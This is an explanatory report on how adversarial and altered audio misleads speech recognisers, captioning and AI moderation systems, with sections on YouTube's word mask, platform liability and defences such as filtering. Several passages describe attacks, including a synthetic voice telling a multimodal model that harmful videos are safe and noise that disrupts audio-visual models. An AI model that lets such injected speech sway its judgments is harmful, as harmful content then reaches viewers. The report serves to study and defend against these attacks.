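Companies publish little about how they moderate audio. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, report that commercial products typically combine neural networks with fixed rules, and that Baidu uses a long list of prohibited terms alongside its models. They inferred from the products' responses that most transcribe the sound first and then check the text.

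Suppose the opening jingle of the ten-minute cooking video contains a sound that the recogniser transcribes as a threat to stab somebody, though nobody says those words. The transcript matches the word list and raises the classifier's score. The larger model also receives frames of a hand holding a kitchen knife, which could make the threat look more credible. The software then flags the harmless video.

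Now suppose the cook spends a minute abusing an ethnic group while frying onions, and the recogniser transcribes none of it, perhaps because of a silencing prefix like those described earlier. The video stays up because the list and the classifier have no text from that minute to check, and the frames show only cooking.

Ye and colleagues describe similar errors that occur without an attacker. The systems they describe miss violations when the evidence is in the sound but not in the transcript, and flag harmless videos when the transcript contains risky words that the tone and picture show to be innocent. A moderator reviewing a wrongly flagged video has to judge what the speaker meant. Transcript words that nobody said should be easier to deal with, since the moderator only has to play the clip, but this works only if a person reviews the video.

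### Moderation from transcripts and from sound

TikTok's researchers compared a moderation model that received a transcript with one that received the audio. Both also received the same contextual information about each video. The test samples came from three months of traffic in more than 100 languages. One set had about 45,500 samples, 12% of which broke rules on sexual content, and the other had 117,403, 8% of which broke rules on violence. At least three people labelled each sample.

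The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged videos that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking videos that the software flags. Suppose 120 of 1,000 videos break a rule, and the software flags 200 videos, 90 of which break the rule. Its precision is 45% and its recall is 75%.

Flagging more videos raises recall but usually lowers precision. Researchers therefore try every cut-off, plot precision against recall and measure the area under the curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random ranking scores about the share of videos that break the rule, which is 0.12 for the sexual set and 0.08 for the violent one.

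| What the model received | Sexual content (95% interval) | Violent content (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 (0.402 to 0.495) | 0.559 (0.520 to 0.599) |
| Sound, with the language and vision parts left unchanged | 0.488 (0.442 to 0.534) | 0.562 (0.525 to 0.602) |
| Sound, with the whole model retrained | 0.554 (0.509 to 0.599) | 0.580 (0.542 to 0.619) |

The transcript model was far better than chance on both sets. Adding sound raised the sexual-content score by 0.107, and the intervals for the first and last rows don't overlap. The gain on violent content was 0.021, which could easily be noise.

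Most of the improvement came from retraining the whole model. Replacing the transcript with sound without changing the language and vision parts added 0.041 on sexual content and 0.003 on violent content. It isn't clear whether the transcript model was also fully retrained, and if it wasn't, the comparison favours the sound model.

The study also can't show how much harm wrong transcripts do because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, their comparison doesn't separate the value of tone and background noise from the effect of transcription errors. Sexual content in particular may involve sounds that even an accurate transcript would leave out. None of the experiments involved adversarial audio, and nobody outside the company can repeat them because the data and exact policies are private.

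In a second experiment, the researchers trained two versions of their model with the same budget, one mostly on transcribing speech and the other on a broader mix of audio tasks. The first made fewer transcription errors on a multilingual test (20.3% against 29.9%) but was worse at moderation, scoring 0.459 on sexual content and 0.517 on violent content, against 0.565 and 0.580 for the second. So a platform can't assume that a more accurate speech recogniser will give it better moderation. Moderation often depends on a few words, and a recogniser can get those wrong even when its average error rate is low.

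A moderation model that takes in the sound directly avoids the false transcript but is still open to attack. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built noise that disrupts models that take in sound, picture and text together. With white-box access to one such model, VideoLLaMA2, their strongest attack made 96% of its correct answers wrong on one set of questions about videos, without changing the picture. The figure was 14% on questions about musical performances, and the noise transferred poorly to other models. They didn't test moderation. The attacker couldn't choose which wrong answer the model gave, so the noise would be poorly suited to getting a particular video removed or approved.

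### Altered speech and moderation products

The 2025 test by Wang and colleagues measured how often moderation products miss harmful speech that somebody has altered. The researchers first collected 2,000 clips from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok to see how people disguise speech to get past moderation. They sorted the methods into 14 types, covering changes to basic properties of the sound, changes to how the words are spoken, and audio effects.

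They then turned written abuse, pornography and spam into synthetic speech, applied the alterations and submitted the altered clips to five commercial products. They counted a miss as an error only if the product had caught the same clip before the alteration.

| Product | Language | Unaltered harmful clips caught | Average share missed after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | English | 187 of 200 | 18.3% |
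| Gladia | English | 139 of 200 | 38.6% |
| NextData | Chinese | 241 of 300 | 16.7% |
| Baidu | Chinese | 233 of 300 | 35.1% |
| Tencent | Chinese | 86 of 200 | 51.1% |

Averaging the published results for each alteration gives slightly lower rates, from about 15% for NextData to 46% for Tencent. These averages cover a wide range, from alterations that had no effect on a product to ones that got past it almost every time.

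Tencent's product apparently missed more than half of the harmful clips before anyone altered them, so the alterations account for only some of its failures. The table is also a poor guide to which product is best, because the products covered different languages and kinds of content.

Three annotators checked 2,000 of the altered clips and rated their agreement that a clip was toxic at 4.91 out of 5 on average. The test doesn't show whether moderation failed because the recogniser wrote the wrong words or because the text check passed the right ones.

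The researchers also retrained an open moderation model from the games company Roblox on altered clips. Its miss rate on insults and pornography, averaged over the alterations, fell from about 57% to 7%. The model still missed 40% of the insults under one alteration, although the researchers describe the remaining errors as close to zero. The share of harmless clips it wrongly flagged rose from about 1.4% to 3.3%. The test sets were small, but an increase of that size would matter on a platform where nearly all uploads are harmless.

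Harmless speech that software misreads as harmful got much less attention. The researchers knew that some alterations could cause this error but deliberately left such cases out of the test of commercial products. There is good evidence that altered sound lets harmful speech through, but very little on how often it gets harmless speech flagged.

### Speech that calls a harmful video safe

Models that take in the whole video can also be misled by ordinary, audible speech. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added a synthetic voice to the soundtracks of videos without changing the pictures. In the moderation test, they used harmful YouTube videos from the MetaHarm collection, including scenes of physical danger and harassment, and the voice described each video as safe.

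The model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, labelled 26.16% of the harmful videos as harmful when the soundtrack was unaltered. Adding a reassuring sentence reduced this to 8.04%, and adding a few reassuring words reduced it to 20.41%. The same sentence reduced detection of harmful still images from 35.56% to 13.51%.

Even without an attack, the model missed almost three-quarters of the harmful videos, too many for a platform to rely on it. The sentence also made the model less likely to flag harmless videos, so it seems to have pushed every answer towards "harmless" rather than hidden anything specific to the harmful ones. A platform that tuned the model for moderation might get quite different results.

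Stronger models were also vulnerable, though the researchers tested them on general questions, not moderation. When a voice stated a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about a video, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose that answer 32% of the time, compared with 10% without the voice. Fine-tuning Qwen on videos with misleading speech reduced the rate at which it chose the attacker's answer only from 60.6% to 52.0%.

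Viewers would usually hear the voice. At the loudness used in the main experiments, the 16 listeners noticed it every time and understood all the words in 83% of their ratings. When the voice was so quiet that listeners missed it in 77% of ratings, Qwen's rate of choosing the attacker's answer rose only from 18.3% to 21.9%.

In these experiments, a voice spoke the reassuring sentence aloud, so a transcript containing it would be accurate. Adversarial audio could put such a sentence into the transcript without viewers hearing it, though this is an inference. The model would then receive the sentence as text, which isn't always more persuasive than speech. On the general questions, a misleading text prompt worked better than a voice against Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but worse against the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Nobody appears to have tested a moderation system against a reassuring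 sentence hidden this way.

### What uploaders and viewers could lose

YouTube says in its advertising guidelines that it may remove videos that violate its Community Guidelines, and that unsuitable content may earn limited advertising money or none. In its advice for gaming channels, it adds that age-restricted videos may also get limited or no advertising, and that it counts violations in the sound or the picture, including text, thumbnails and titles.

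Treating automatic captions as part of that text would be an inference. YouTube's help page on automatic captions says that the setting for hiding potentially inappropriate words doesn't affect a video's monetisation status, but this doesn't settle whether the software that makes advertising decisions uses its own transcript.

Some evidence suggests that single wrong words do little damage. According to Search Engine Journal, YouTube has said that isolated strong words alone don't make a video lose its advertising. The children's videos that Ramesh and colleagues studied had obscenities in their captions but were still online when the researchers collected them, which suggests that one bad word in YouTube's captions isn't enough for removal. However, popular children's channels may get more lenient treatment than a new uploader, and the study didn't look at advertising or age limits.

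A false transcript can cost an uploader money only if the sound that causes it still works after the platform processes the video, the recogniser used for moderation outputs the false words, and the software acts on them without a person noticing the mistake. The laboratory results make each step plausible on some system, but nobody appears to have documented the whole sequence on a public platform, either as an attack or as an accident.

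An appeal against a removal caused by a false transcript should be easy to win, because anyone who plays the video can hear that the words aren't there. But an uploader who is told only that the video broke the rules on violent threats may not guess that a transcript was responsible. The captions may not show the error, since the moderation system could be using a different speech recogniser from the one that wrote them. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for a removal, including information on any use of automated means. Larger platforms must also let users complain, and can't leave decisions on those complaints entirely to software. Even if an appeal succeeds, a video restored after a week may have missed most of its audience.

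This gives the supplier of reused sound a second possible motive. If a background track made a recogniser output threats, every video that used the track could attract moderators' attention. The obstacles described earlier also apply here.

When moderation software makes mistakes, viewers lose harmless videos and see or hear harmful ones. If abusive speech produces a clean transcript, deaf viewers cannot read the abuse, so they may recommend or share the video without knowing what is in it, and they are unlikely to report it.

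### Legal responsibility for the text

No court in the United States or the European Union appears to have decided whether machine-written captions are the platform's own text. This matters when a caption is itself unlawful, for example because it falsely accuses a named person of a crime.

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, a platform isn't treated as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This protection doesn't cover information that the platform helped to create or develop. A transcript of an uploader's speech has features of both kinds of information.

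The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) reviews court rulings on software that processes users' content. One federal court in California held that X kept its Section 230 protection from liability for users' content when it used AI to moderate posts. The same court found that Meta might lose that protection where its AI tools had enhanced or revised advertisements, but left the question to be decided on the facts. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous challenge video to a child. None of these cases concerned captions.

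The platform's best argument is that captioning is neutral, because the system applies the same process to every video. Fortune (2025) explains that courts have protected algorithms that organise or match users' content without altering it. Fortune also reports the opposing argument, that AI output falls outside Section 230 because the platform's own software generates it. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* includes a 2025 ruling along similar lines, in which a court treated the data company LiveRamp as a provider of the profiles it had compiled about people because it was at least partly responsible for creating them.

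An accurate caption only repeats the uploader's words, so a platform should have a fairly strong claim to protection under Section 230. The claim is weaker when the software adds a false sentence by accident, because no user said it. Adversarial audio might improve the platform's position, because the attacker chose the words and built the sound to produce them. A court could reasonably treat the attacker as the person who provided the information. These are inferences from cases about other kinds of software. Even if Section 230 did not apply, the injured person would have to prove defamation or some other legal claim.

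Section 230 also protects good-faith decisions to take content down, so an American uploader whose video is removed because of a false transcript would probably have little chance of winning damages.

The EU's Digital Services Act exempts hosts from liability for information they store at users' request, unless the hosts know it is illegal. Two judgments in 2026 narrowed an almost identical exemption in the older e-commerce law. The first, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Information society services* (2026), partly concerned a driving app that passed on users' warnings about roadside checks. The court held that a provider controls users' information, and loses the exemption, if it uses an algorithm to determine how, under what conditions and in which order to rebroadcast it.

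Cowper-Coles and Mountain (2026) point out in *The hosting defence* that merely categorising and indexing uploads to make them more accessible doesn't count as control. Captions also make a video more accessible, and a captioning system doesn't decide who sees it. But captioning creates new text, whereas indexing leaves the user's information unchanged. A false caption is hard to describe as information the user asked the platform to store, unless the user designed the audio to produce it.

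The second judgment involved YouTube directly. Italy's communications regulator had fined Google €750,000 because a creator who shared advertising revenue with the company had posted videos promoting gambling. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Multimedia platforms* (2026), Google can't claim to be a neutral intermediary if it reviewed the channel's main theme, its most viewed or newest videos and the associated data before signing the partnership. The Italian court still has to decide whether Google could reasonably have been unaware of the gambling content. The ruling could weaken YouTube's protection for channels in its partner programme, although a review of a channel's theme would be unlikely to reveal one false caption.

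Both judgments interpret the older law. The law firm Matheson's commentary, *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, says the court may well apply the same reasoning to the Digital Services Act, which kept the relevant wording. It also stresses that a platform without the exemption isn't automatically liable, because questions such as fault and causation remain to be decided.

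A complaint can change the platform's legal position. Under recital 22 of the Act, which Hannes Snellman reproduces, a host that learns of illegal content must act quickly to remove it or disable access to it in order to keep its liability exemption. A person whom a caption falsely accuses of a crime could therefore do more by reporting it than by arguing about who wrote it. A caption that only makes a speaker sound foolish or rude usually isn't illegal. In that case the duty wouldn't apply, and the uploader would have to correct the text.

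## YouTube's word mask and human correction of captions

YouTube has two safeguards that can deal with a false caption before anyone complains. A word mask replaces certain words in automatic captions with the blank "[ __ ]", and YouTube asks uploaders to check the text.

### How the mask works

YouTube applies the mask by default to automatic captions on uploaded videos and live streams, and to auto-translated subtitles. The mask doesn't change the soundtrack or manually edited captions. Creators can turn it off by deselecting "Don't show potentially inappropriate words" in their channel's advanced settings. YouTube's help page doesn't list the masked words, so creators have to find them by trial and error.

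YouTube introduced the mask in September 2020 and says it helps prevent inappropriate words from appearing by mistake. Ramesh and colleagues published their counts from children's videos more than a year later, so masking probably explains part of why YouTube's captions had so few of the crudest words.

Amazon Transcribe gives the choice to its customers. According to AWS's *Using custom vocabulary filters to delete, mask, or flag words*, they can supply a list of words and have the software replace them with three asterisks, delete them or tag them. A tag leaves the word in the transcript but marks it in the data so that an editor can find it. The filter applies only to exact matches. Amazon also masks racially sensitive terms automatically, and a customer who wants to see them has to ask technical support.

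Microsoft Teams used to mask profanity in live captions by default. When Microsoft added a switch to turn the mask off, BetaNews' *About f@cking time! Microsoft Team caters for non-prudish users* reported that some users had complained that it censored innocuous words. Microsoft (2026) later told customers that the mask would be off by default starting in June, citing accuracy, accessibility and regional rules, including the EU's.

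| | Default in 2026 | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | On | The creator |
| Amazon Transcribe | On for racially sensitive terms; other words need the customer's own list | The customer who orders the transcript |
| Microsoft Teams live captions | Off, except for people who had already chosen a setting | Each person reading the captions |

### Three captions

Nobody appears to have tested YouTube's mask against adversarial audio, but its documented behaviour is enough to predict what it should do with three captions, assuming that the slur and "bitch" are both on YouTube's list.

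| Spoken words | What the recogniser writes | What the viewer reads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary talk, with an attack sound added | A slur | "[ __ ]" |
| Ordinary talk, with an attack sound added | "We know where your children go to school" | "We know where your children go to school" |
| "Beach towel" | "Bitch towel" | "[ __ ] towel" |

YouTube's word mask hides a slur that an attack puts in the captions. That could help a creator who has unknowingly used someone else's doctored music, or whose live stream picks up adversarial audio from an intruder's loudspeaker. It doesn't stop a hostile uploader, who can turn it off. A creator who has turned it off so that real swearing appears also loses the protection. If YouTube's filter needs exact matches, as Amazon's does, a plural or an unusual spelling would get through unless it had its own entry in the word list.

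The threat passes the word mask because each of its words is harmless. A longer list wouldn't help, since the mask would have to blank out "children" or "school" everywhere. Nearly all the phrases in the published attacks would pass for the same reason, including "transfer the payment" and "Next week's meeting is cancelled", as would the caption that changes a bank's "denied" to "allowed". Most people who want to deceive viewers rather than shock them don't need any word on the list.

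In the beach towel example, the mask works as YouTube designed it to, and a child reading the captions doesn't see a swear word. But an adult will probably take the blank to mean that the speaker swore. The blank also makes the error harder to correct, because a reader might have worked out "beach" from "bitch". In *An Exploration of Captioning Practices and Challenges of Individual Content Creators* (2022), deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers told interviewers that spelling and grammar errors didn't affect their understanding much, because they could predict the right word from the context.

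The same blank can stand for a real obscenity, a misheard word or an attacker's slur, and a reader cannot tell which.

Human captioners can guard against accidental swear words and still write the ones a speaker says, whereas YouTube's mask removes both. Robson, in advice published by the National Court Reporters Association, suggests that live captioners make swear words very hard to write by accident, for example by requiring a double keystroke. One captioner keeps no obscenities in her dictionary and spells them out letter by letter when she needs them.

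### Masking real speech

Deaf viewers objected to the mask as soon as it appeared. They mainly argue that captions should show what people say, and that hearing viewers still hear the masked words. Rikki Poynter, the campaigner who had complained about jokes in viewer-written captions, called the practice "infantilizing deaf people, especially adults". The Limping Chicken's *Frustration as Instagram Stories automatic captions feature censors swear words* (2021) quotes her alongside critics of Instagram, which had just launched captions that replaced swear words with symbols and bleeped the audio.

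Masking can also make a sentence ambiguous. A post on the accessibility site ericwbailey.website compares "This is fucked up", which describes a disturbing situation, with "This is cocked up", which means somebody has botched something. The two captions are identical when the word is masked.

Some masked words are not profanity. In the forum post *Canvas Studio Auto-generated Captions Censoring Words*, a university administrator describes how captioning software masked "pornography" and "orgasm" in a lecture where both words were essential. The lecturer could restore them by hand, but the administrator argued that she shouldn't have had to, and that students who depended on the captions were losing out.

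YouTube defends the mask as a guard against mistakes, and evidence from children's videos shows that those mistakes happen. Facebook, which owned Instagram, told The Limping Chicken that nobody should have to experience offensive language on the app and that users could edit the text to unblock a word. Both companies leave speakers to restore the real words. Khalifa (2020), in *Why you should never censor audible profanity in captions/subtitles?*, considered the mask a bad idea even as a protection against errors. On the accompanying podcast page, Khalifa added that few creators are likely to change a default setting.

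A reader of The Limping Chicken disagreed with Poynter, arguing that bleeps and masks treat everyone like children because hearing people watch these videos too. She suggested letting each viewer choose. Her point about hearing viewers applies to Instagram, where the bleep covered the sound, but not to YouTube, where only the captions change. Her suggestion is close to what Teams now does, and it seems the best answer to her objection. Adults who turned the mask off would sometimes see an obscenity that nobody said, but they would also see the ones that people did say. A platform could still keep the mask on for children's channels.

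### Review after publication

YouTube publishes automatic captions without waiting for the creator to check them, so viewers can read a false sentence before the creator does. The sentence stays in the captions if the creator never checks them. When correcting captions, creators can also restore spoken words that the mask has removed, since the mask doesn't affect manually edited captions.

Live captions leave no time for review. YouTube offers them automatically only for English streams set to normal latency, which has the longest delay. It has been rolling them out to channels with more than 1,000 subscribers. When the stream ends, YouTube discards the live captions and generates new ones from the recording, and the new captions may differ.

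Replacing the live captions after a stream limits how long a false caption can do harm, but it also removes the evidence. A viewer who complains the next day may find correct captions, and a creator who checks the new ones won't learn what the audience read. If the attack sound is still in the recording, it could also mislead the recogniser that produces the new captions. It is unknown whether the attack would work twice, because YouTube doesn't say whether the same model produces both sets of captions.

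Speech can be ten times faster than typing, so correcting machine captions during an event takes at least three typists if they aren't professionals, according to the research review in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025). Such a team removes around 30% of the errors. On the talk clips where YouTube's error rate was 18%, that would still leave about one word in eight wrong. The typists tend to correct the errors that matter most for understanding, so they might well fix an obscenity or a bizarre sentence first.

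Holding live captions back until somebody had checked them would probably also make live video harder to follow. For *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) surveyed 216 people about captions on clips of live American television. When captions arrived with the original broadcast delay, which averaged 8.5 seconds, participants' rating of their own understanding fell from 5.65 to 4.74 on a seven-point scale. A two-second delay on machine captions lowered it only from 5.70 to 5.49. Several participants found delays more disruptive than errors, and one preferred incomplete captions in time with the speech to better ones that lagged behind.

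### Why a reviewer has to listen

Mishra and colleagues, who built the television captioning system, observe that editors can delete spurious words on sight but have to listen to the audio to recover missing ones. Editors can spot a phrase repeated twenty times or a stray "thanks for watching" without the audio, but not a spurious sentence that is fluent and fits the subject.

*6 Reasons Why Automatic Captions Are a Big Problem* repeats an example from W3C, the web standards organisation. A cook says to broil something "for 4 to 5 minutes" and not to preheat the oven. The captions read "45 minutes" and "You should know to preheat the oven". Both captions are grammatical, and someone reading them without the sound would have little reason to doubt them. The language models used to try to repair obscenities in children's captions had the same limitation, since they worked only from the text.

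An attacker can choose a false caption that fits the video. "Next week's meeting is cancelled" would look normal in the transcript of almost any meeting, so a reviewer has to listen to that part of the video to find out that nobody said it.

If the sound is degraded speech, a reviewer who reads the caption first could be primed to hear the attacker's phrase in the noise and approve it as correct. Listening first would reduce that risk, although none of the studies of caption correction tested this.

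In *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (2025), ten transcribers of Bambara, a West African language, corrected machine transcripts of recordings that software had cut into pieces averaging 2.2 seconds. They had to play each piece and correct its transcript before going on to the next. This method is thorough, but few people would use it on their own videos.

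### The time it takes

Three studies of corrected machine transcripts give a rough idea of the work involved in correcting captions. Mishra and colleagues asked 15 professional captioners to edit transcripts of 35 programmes without telling them which of two systems had produced each one. *Halving transcription time* (2025) describes a student who corrected transcripts of about 9 hours and 40 minutes of interviews over 19 sessions. Fong, Borsky and colleagues timed the editing of 239 speeches and estimated how long editing would take if the machine transcript were perfect (*Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament*, 2018).

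| Material | Error rate of the machine transcript | Minutes of work per hour of sound |
|---|---|---|
| Television, older system | 6.99% | 254 |
| Television, newer system | 5.36% | 222 |
| Interviews | 17.4% | 139 |
| Parliamentary speeches, estimate | 0% | 154 |

(The television error rates come from 100 programmes that included the 35 in the editing study.)

The interviews had by far the most errors and took the least time, so an error rate from one kind of material is little help in predicting the work another kind will need. Television has music and overlapping voices, and the captioners were probably working to a higher standard than a student preparing interviews for research.

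For television, the newer system made 23% fewer errors but saved only 13% of the editing time. The estimate from Iceland also suggests that a large part of the work is listening and reading, which a better recogniser doesn't remove. But the student took less time than that estimate despite a 17.4% error rate, so the estimate can't be a general minimum.

At these rates, correcting the captions for a ten-minute cooking video takes between 23 and 42 minutes, and someone who posts every day might reasonably decide to skip it. W3C's *Captions/Subtitles* also warns that correcting automatic captions takes quite a bit of time for people who don't do it regularly. Correction is still faster than typing everything from scratch as long as fewer than about 30% of the words are wrong.

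However, a creator does not need to correct all the captions to catch an attack. Playing the video once with the captions on takes ten minutes, and anyone paying attention should notice a sentence that nobody spoke. None of the three studies timed this kind of check. It would be the most useful habit for YouTube to encourage, and software that flagged suspicious passages could shorten it.

### What accessibility rules require

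W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which many laws and organisations adopt, require captions for recorded video at the basic level, A, and for live video at the next level, AA. According to W3C, automatic captions don't meet accessibility requirements unless somebody has confirmed that they are fully accurate, and they usually need significant editing. W3C points out that a single missing "not" can make a caption contradict the speaker.

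In the United States, state and local governments with at least 50,000 residents must meet level AA of WCAG 2.1 by 26 April 2027, and smaller ones by 26 April 2028, according to the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026). The department postponed both dates by a year after hearing that the work was taking more money and staff than expected. A city council that posts its meetings on YouTube would probably have to do more than leave the automatic captions in place.

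Some institutions set stricter rules for themselves than YouTube does. Stanford University's *Captions* requires a person to review and edit automatic captions before publication, which YouTube does not require.

American television has the most detailed accuracy rules. Federal Communications Commission regulations, available online in the eCFR, require captions to match the spoken words in the order spoken. Captions must also convey the sound to deaf and hard-of-hearing people as fully as the audio does to everyone else, and must mirror any slang that a programme uses on purpose. A mask that blanked out audible swearing would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

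The regulations also contain voluntary best practices, which define accuracy for live captions as the percentage of correct words. For example, a programme of 7,000 words with 70 errors is 99% accurate. At that level, a ten-minute video of 1,500 words could have 15 errors, so an attacker's eight-word threat would fit within the limit. For recorded programmes, the best practices call for error-free captions.

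None of this applies to an ordinary YouTuber. The commission has a separate rule for online video, and its definition of video programming excludes "consumer-generated media" (eCFR, *Closed captioning of video programming delivered using Internet protocol*). Singleton (2021), then head of the commission's Disability Rights Office, explained in *Regulatory Overview* that the online rule covers full-length programmes that have already appeared with captions on American television. The rule does not cover programmes that only stream online.

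### The viewers least able to notice

Even for television, enforcement starts largely with complaints. A viewer has 60 days to file one, and a complaint to the commission has to describe the problem in detail, with the date and time. This process works for missing or garbled captions but much less well for fluent, false ones, because the people who depend most on captions can't compare them with the sound.

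*Perspectives of Deaf and Hard of Hearing Viewers of Captions* (2020) describes viewers' dependence on captions for lessons, breaking news on television, YouTube and social media. A hearing viewer can usually check a strange caption by listening, but someone who is profoundly deaf has only the picture, the surrounding text and perhaps the speaker's lips. Lip-reading is impossible when the speaker is off screen or facing away, which viewers in the 2022 interviews raised as a problem with live streams.

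Deaf and hard-of-hearing people differ greatly in their ability to check captions. In *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (2024), frustration with caption errors was especially apparent among people who used their hearing or lipreading while they watched, which gave them something to compare the captions with. Apart from hearing people who watch with captions on, they are probably the group most likely to report a false caption.

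Thompson and colleagues have the best numbers on how well viewers' opinions track caption errors. They compared ratings from their 216 participants with three error measures, using 70 clips. In each case they used captions without delay:

| Measure | Correlation with ratings, television captions | Correlation with ratings, machine captions |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | −0.69 | −0.39 |
| ACE2, which gives more weight to important words | −0.63 | −0.29 |
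| NER, which trained people score by hand | 0.65 | 0.38 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that ratings always fell as errors rose, and 0 would mean no relationship. The sign is reversed for NER, where a higher score is better. Ratings followed errors much less closely for machine captions than for television captions, most of which people had probably written. Viewers rated both about equally, although the machine captions had a considerably lower word error rate.

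One explanation is that a machine's mistakes often read fluently, so viewers who can't hear the speech miss them, but Thompson and colleagues didn't test this. The machine captions may also have varied less in quality from clip to clip, which would weaken the correlation regardless of what viewers noticed.

The survey has another limit that matters more for false captions. Participants rated how well they had understood each clip but were not tested on its content. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures differ, and defend the choice because they wanted to measure viewers' own experience. However, a viewer who reads "45 minutes" in place of "4 to 5 minutes" would probably report understanding the recipe perfectly. To find out how often captions mislead people, researchers would need to ask viewers what the speaker said.

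Deaf creators face the same difficulty when they review their own videos. They know what they said, but if they interview a hearing guest or add a background track, they need someone else to listen.

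## Filtering the sound and comparing several recognisers

Software can look for false captions without anyone having to listen, which would especially help deaf creators. One approach filters the sound before the recogniser transcribes it, to try to disrupt any attack. Another, the ensemble check, transcribes the same sound several times, using different recognisers or altered copies, and flags differences between the transcripts.

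### Filtering before transcription

A digital recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. Whisper takes 16,000 samples a second, so its input can carry sound up to 8 kHz, and downsampling to 8,000 samples a second discards everything above 4 kHz. A low-pass filter weakens sound above a chosen frequency, and a high-pass filter weakens sound below one. Speech remains understandable in a fairly narrow band, as on an old telephone line, so filtering can remove a perturbation outside that band and leave the words understandable.

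Cheng and colleagues filtered 44 ALIF sounds, all of which had worked on the speech services they were made for:

| Treatment | Frequencies that remain | Sounds that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Downsampling to 12 kHz | Below 6 kHz | 17 of 44 (38.64%) |
| Low-pass filter at 6 kHz | Mostly below 6 kHz | 16 of 44 (36.36%) |
| Low-pass filter at 4 kHz | Mostly below 4 kHz | 12 of 44 (27.27%) |
| Downsampling to 8 kHz | Below 4 kHz | 9 of 44 (20.45%) |
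| High-pass filter at 500 Hz | Mostly above 500 Hz | 6 of 44 (13.64%) |

The high-pass filter probably worked best because ALIF had already weakened the low frequencies to make the phrase harder to follow, and the filter removed most of what was left. Older attacks did worse. Cheng and colleagues report that all the sounds from OCCAM, which needed about 30,000 queries, failed after downsampling to 12 kHz. ALIF's distortion is mostly in the frequency range of speech, so a filter can't remove it without damaging the words.

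Across all five treatments, the sounds made for Microsoft's service still worked in 20 of 50 trials, while those made for Amazon's worked in only 8 of 60, although Amazon's service was the easiest to attack. The Amazon sounds were evidently close to the point where the recogniser stops transcribing the phrase.

Cheng and colleagues don't report how the filters affected the transcription of ordinary speech, and they didn't test the filters against an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the defence and prepares for it. They write that ALIF could become more robust if the attacker knew the downsampling strategy, but they call that a strong assumption.

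The assumption that the attacker makes the sounds without the filter in place seems weak for a subtitling tool that the attacker can query. ALIF keeps only the sounds that the target transcribes correctly. If the tool filtered every upload, the attacker's queries would pass through the filter too, and the search would keep only sounds that survived it, even if the attacker didn't know about the filter. The 44 sounds mostly failed because the services had no filter when the group made them. A permanent filter would still help if it forced the attacker to distort the phrase less, because more listeners would then understand it.

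### What filtering costs

Liao and colleagues measured both the cost and the benefit of filtering on Whisper's small model. They compared a low-pass filter with three other defences that act when the recogniser runs. AudioPure uses a generative model to clean the sound. WaveGuard rebuilds or simplifies it, and PVP Vote is a voting method. The figures are word error rates on English audiobook recordings:

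| Sound | No defence | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure | PVP Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 4.8% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| Silencing prefix from 2024 | 99.5% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 6.8% | 79.5% |
| Strongest older perturbation (VMI-FGSM) | 78.8% | 42.0% | 55.4% | 42.4% | 78.3% |
| Liao and colleagues' own attack | 75.4% | 68.4% | 57.0% | 70.9% | 78.6% |

The low-pass filter added 1.7 errors per hundred words of ordinary speech, or about 25 in a ten-minute video of 1,500 words. The increase in errors was larger in Mandarin, where the filter raised the share of wrong characters from 6.3% to 10.0% and AudioPure raised it to 27.7%. No platform would accept so many errors in everyday captions. A platform could, however, caption the original sound and use the filtered copy only for comparison.

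The filter almost completely stopped the silencing prefix. Wong and Shen had found something similar on Whisper's smallest English model, where a cut-off between 6.5 and 7 kHz weakened their prefix the most. Mu-law compression, a telephone method that stores each sample in 8 bits instead of 16, made no difference. They didn't test an attacker who had prepared for the filter.

Liu and colleagues write that training their GhostPrefix sounds to work through a loudspeaker also partly prepares them for filtering, resampling and recompression. They don't expect any single defence to be enough, and they warn that filtering makes live captions slower and less accurate.

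Liao and colleagues' own attack got through all four defences. However, the comparison is little help in judging WaveGuard as a detector, because an error rate measures only the quality of the cleaned-up transcript. WaveGuard's designers meant it to compare two transcripts and raise an alarm.

### Training on attack sounds

Adversarial training, which means retraining the recogniser on attack sounds, stopped the silencing prefix but not Liao and colleagues' attack. Liu and colleagues call it the most direct countermeasure to their prefixes and suggest training on many different ones. Retraining takes computing time and may make the recogniser worse at ordinary speech.

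The four retrained versions of Whisper that Liao and colleagues tested were a little less accurate than the original in English, getting 5.7% to 5.9% of words in ordinary speech wrong, compared with 4.8%. In Mandarin they made slightly fewer errors than the original, probably because their training recordings came from the same collection as the test.

Cheng and colleagues expect training on altered waveforms to do little against ALIF. They suggest altering the internal representation of the phrase during training instead, but they couldn't try it because the recognisers they attacked were closed.

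Anyone who tried it would have to decide the correct transcript of an ALIF sound, which is a badly distorted synthesiser saying, for example, "unlock the door". If the training transcript is "unlock the door", the recogniser gets better at writing the attacker's phrase. If the transcript is blank, the recogniser learns to ignore badly distorted speech, and it may then drop the words of people talking in a noisy street or people with a speech disorder. Nobody appears to have measured this effect.

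### Comparing several recognisers

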